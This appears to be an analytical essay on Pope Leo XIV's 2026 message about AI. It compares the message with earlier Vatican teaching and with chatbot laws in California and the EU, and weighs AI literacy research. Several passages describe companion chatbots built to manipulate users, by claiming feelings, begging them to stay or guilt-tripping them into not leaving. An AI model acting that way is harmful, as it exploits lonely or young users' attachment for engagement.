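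Subsidiarity also gives a reason to object to concentrated power even when those who hold it behave well. When a company's staff decide how a chatbot talks to children in fifty countries, they take that decision away from parents and teachers who could have made it better. Leo does not mention subsidiarity in the 2026 message, but he assigns duties at several levels, from families to "supranational regulators", which fits the principle. He does not explain how to settle disputes between levels.

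### From a voluntary pledge to a binding treaty

The Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) relied mainly on the goodwill of its signatories. They agreed to six principles:

1. Transparency: people must be able to get an explanation of an AI system.
2. Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings.
3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
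4. Impartiality: AI must not create bias or act on it.
5. Reliability: AI must work dependably.
6. Security and privacy: AI must work securely and respect users' privacy.

The Vatican pledge also requires that people know when they are interacting with a machine and that nobody use AI to exploit people, "especially those who are most vulnerable". Both demands anticipate Leo's concerns about chatbots. The pledge is not papal teaching, so it has less authority than *Antiqua et nova*, but it shows that people in Vatican circles had held these concerns for almost six years.

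The Rome Call pledge has no procedure for inspecting signatories and no penalty for breaking it. Its third principle is worded more strictly on the Rome Call's web page *The Call*, which requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does but doesn't say who would check. On the pledge's first anniversary, the Pontifical Academy for Life conceded that more ethical reflection was needed "to make our commitment truly incisive", according to the UN's food agency, the FAO, a signatory.

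The Rome Call had already said that some legal regulation was indispensable, particularly for technologies such as facial recognition. Pope Francis went further in the peace message, writing that it is not enough to presume that designers will act ethically. He wanted bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people AI affects. He also urged nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". It would encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones. He wanted the poor and powerless to have a voice in the debate.

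Six weeks after publishing that appeal, Francis repeated it in the 2024 communications message and added that regulation "is, of itself, not sufficient".

Governments have partly done what Francis asked. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-state organization separate from the European Union, opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature, and countries outside Europe can join. But its obligations fall mainly on public authorities. It lets each state choose how to address the risks from private companies and excludes national defence, although both subjects were among those that worried Francis most.

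### The three pillars

Leo XIV assigns duties to particular groups under his three pillars of responsibility, cooperation and education. The table compares the main duties with earlier teaching.

| Who must act | What Leo asks in 2026 | Nearest earlier statement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform leaders | Look beyond profit to the common good | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 55 | Repeated |
| Developers | Be open about design and moderation so that users can give informed consent | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 46, on transparent algorithms | Sharpened |
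| Lawmakers | Protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots | Peace message, section 5, on legal responsibility for manipulation | Sharpened |
| Media companies | Put the search for truth before engagement, and mark AI content | 2024 message, on platforms accepting editors' responsibilities | Sharpened |
| Schools | Teach media, information and AI literacy at every level | Peace message, section 7, on critical thinking | Sharpened |
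| Nations acting together | No new treaty | Peace message, section 8 | Absent |

Leo says platform leaders should care about everyone's good as they care for their own sons and daughters. This comparison could be useful, because an executive who does not let his own daughter use his company's chatbot has already judged whether it is safe for children, and Leo invites him to apply that judgment to other people's children. But Leo appeals only to the executive's conscience, which Francis had warned people not to rely on.

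Leo says little about cooperation beyond the claim that no sector can govern AI alone. He writes that the technology industry, legislators, universities, artists, journalists and educators must all be involved. The list suggests that they want the same thing, but a novelist and a company that trains models on her books may want opposite laws. He does not say who should decide in such a case.

### Whether Leo gave up the treaty

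Leo may have left out the appeal for a treaty more because of timing than audience. Francis had just made the appeal when he repeated it in his 2024 message for the same media day, but Leo had not made one himself. Popes address the peace message to governments, so the different audience could also be part of the reason, though Francis's 2024 media day message shows that it cannot be the whole explanation.

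Leo had supported international rules before January. In July 2025, Cardinal Parolin's letter on his behalf to the AI for Good Summit encouraged coordinated local and global governance of AI. After the message, he returned to the subject often:

- In May 2026 he called for robust regulation in the encyclical, according to PBS News. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical supports the essential role of multilateralism, or cooperation among many states.
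- In July he sent another letter to the AI for Good Summit, in which he called for dialogue, as Adibuah (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV tells UN*, reported. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* likewise describes the Holy See as stressing international cooperation.
- In August he asked a network of Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI, according to Arocho Esteves (2026).
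- On 30 October he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency, adds that he wanted clear responsibilities and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

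Some headlines go further. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) describes the Vatican as calling for "binding international guardrails", but the phrase is the newspaper's, not Leo's.

Support for a binding agreement is clearest on weapons. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reported that Leo urged the states meeting in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on autonomous weapons. By May, 130 states had backed a legally binding instrument to prohibit or regulate them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Francis had asked the G7 leaders for a similar ban in 2024, so Leo was continuing an existing policy.

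These requests show that Leo still wants international control of AI. He seems to prefer institutions and a specific ban to the single treaty on all AI that Francis wanted. He has good reasons to, since a treaty that covered both translation apps and missiles would probably be vague, and governments that disagree about free speech might still agree about weapons. But a weapons ban would not protect anyone from a manipulative chatbot, and an institution without binding rules to enforce may accomplish no more than the Rome Call. Leo's January request on chatbots depends on national and regional law.

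### What the law requires

California and the European Union have passed laws that cover some of what Leo wants. California's SB 243, which took effect in the same month as his message, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

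The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, them significant harm. A similar ban covers AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Both laws reflect the Rome Call's demand that people know when they are talking to a machine. But Leo's request is about attachment, which disclosure does little to prevent. In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people grew attached to warm chatbots even though they still mostly regarded them as tools. A fifteen-year-old could read the three-hour reminder, agree that her chatbot is not human, and keep telling it about her day.

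The European ban comes closer, since a company that made users feel guilty about leaving might be manipulating them. But a regulator would have to show that this caused significant harm or was likely to, and the ban's list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. An early draft of the California bill also came closer, because it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

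The law also meets only part of Leo's demand that developers be open about their design principles. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. It does not require them to explain design choices such as making a chatbot so affectionate.

A law that did what Leo asks would have to regulate chatbot design. It could stop chatbots from claiming to have feelings or begging users to stay. Such rules are easier to enforce than a ban on excessive warmth, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot says it is sad but would struggle to measure whether it is too friendly.

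### Paternalism and innovation

Leo writes that regulation can protect people "from forming emotional attachments to chatbots". Taken literally, this is a strange aim for a government. People become attached to old cars and characters in novels, and the state does not intervene. An adult who knows that his chatbot is software, enjoys its company and harms nobody might reasonably ask why legislators should decide what he can become attached to.

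This objection is strong against any law that tries to control users' feelings, but weaker against one that regulates what companies do to produce those feelings. Many countries let adults gamble but still regulate how casinos design their machines. Such rules leave users free to choose while limiting some of the ways companies can steer that choice. The objection is weaker still for children, because the law protects them from many things that adults may choose.

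In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots could foreseeably cause certain harms. Newsom supported the bill's aim but feared that its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban for minors. His fear had some basis, since almost any chatbot that talks freely could foreseeably say something harmful. The bill's supporters could answer that a company should not offer children a product that it cannot make safe for them.

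Critics also argue that regulation slows innovation. A small company may give up if it can't afford the lawyers to deal with a new law, so regulation could strengthen the handful of large companies whose power worries Leo. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies from the most expensive duties, as California did in its law on marking AI content, which covers only systems with more than a million monthly users. But a small companion app can do as much harm to each of its users as a large one, so an exemption makes less sense for rules about manipulation.

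The Vatican generally replies that guiding AI is different from prohibiting it. Leo XIV writes that the task "is not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", and Francis had wanted regulation to stimulate "new and creative approaches". This answers people who think the Church opposes AI as such, but it does not answer a developer whose product a rule would prohibit.

Leo was more open about this in October. Silverman quotes him on a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. *Antiqua et nova* had taken the same position in paragraph 38, which opposed applications that threaten life or human dignity. So the Vatican accepts the technology but would forbid some uses.

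Leo also gave a reason for accepting slower progress, saying that a reliable system in the service of people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Critics could reply that delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a new system finds a treatment for their disease. This objection is strongest for medical research and very weak for companion chatbots, where another six months of testing is unlikely to lead to anyone's death.

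### AI literacy and whether it works

Leo XIV's idea of AI literacy includes understanding how bias arises, why certain posts appear in people's feeds, and how AI companies make money. It also includes checking AI's sources independently, protecting personal data, knowing how to complain, and resisting the urge to treat AI systems as persons.

Much of what Leo says about education repeats earlier teaching. The Vatican's Rome Call asked for new school curricula and for lifelong learning for the elderly. In the peace message, Pope Francis said that education about AI should aim above all at critical thinking, and paragraph 82 of *Antiqua et nova* quotes this. Leo made the idea more specific by listing what people should learn. His most useful addition is how companies make money, because a teenager who knows that a company earns more when she stays online has a reason to be suspicious when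 its chatbot asks her not to leave.

Research on media literacy, which AI literacy builds on, gives some grounds for hope. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested a short set of tips for recognizing false news. Americans who read the tips became 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and some of the improvement remained several weeks later. The tips also made them trust mainstream headlines slightly less. Clark and Lewandowsky similarly found that a general reminder about deepfakes made people doubt a genuine confession.

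Knowing about AI may also make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve logic problems with ChatGPT. On average they overestimated their scores by about 4 points out of 20, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This was a correlation, so it doesn't show that lessons about AI would cause the same problem. But the finding suggests that a course should make pupils check their answers as well as explain how a language model works.

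Literacy probably helps least with the dangers most distinctive of Leo's message. A warning and labels had little effect in the experiment with sponsored books, and a person who understands why a chatbot flatters her can still enjoy the flattery. Rules about design are likely to do more than lessons to prevent these harms, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

Relying on education also leaves most of the work to users. A company can change a setting for a hundred million people in an afternoon, while teaching those people to resist the change would take years. Leo avoids this unfairness by giving duties to companies and lawmakers too. A government that adopted only his proposals for schools, which companies are least likely to oppose, would not be following his advice.

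Leo is right to include older people and those on the margins, but they may be the hardest to help. Guess and colleagues also tested their tips in a largely rural part of northern India, where many people could not read well and few used social media, and found no effect. People in such places first need the basic literacy that Leo associates with the industrial revolution.
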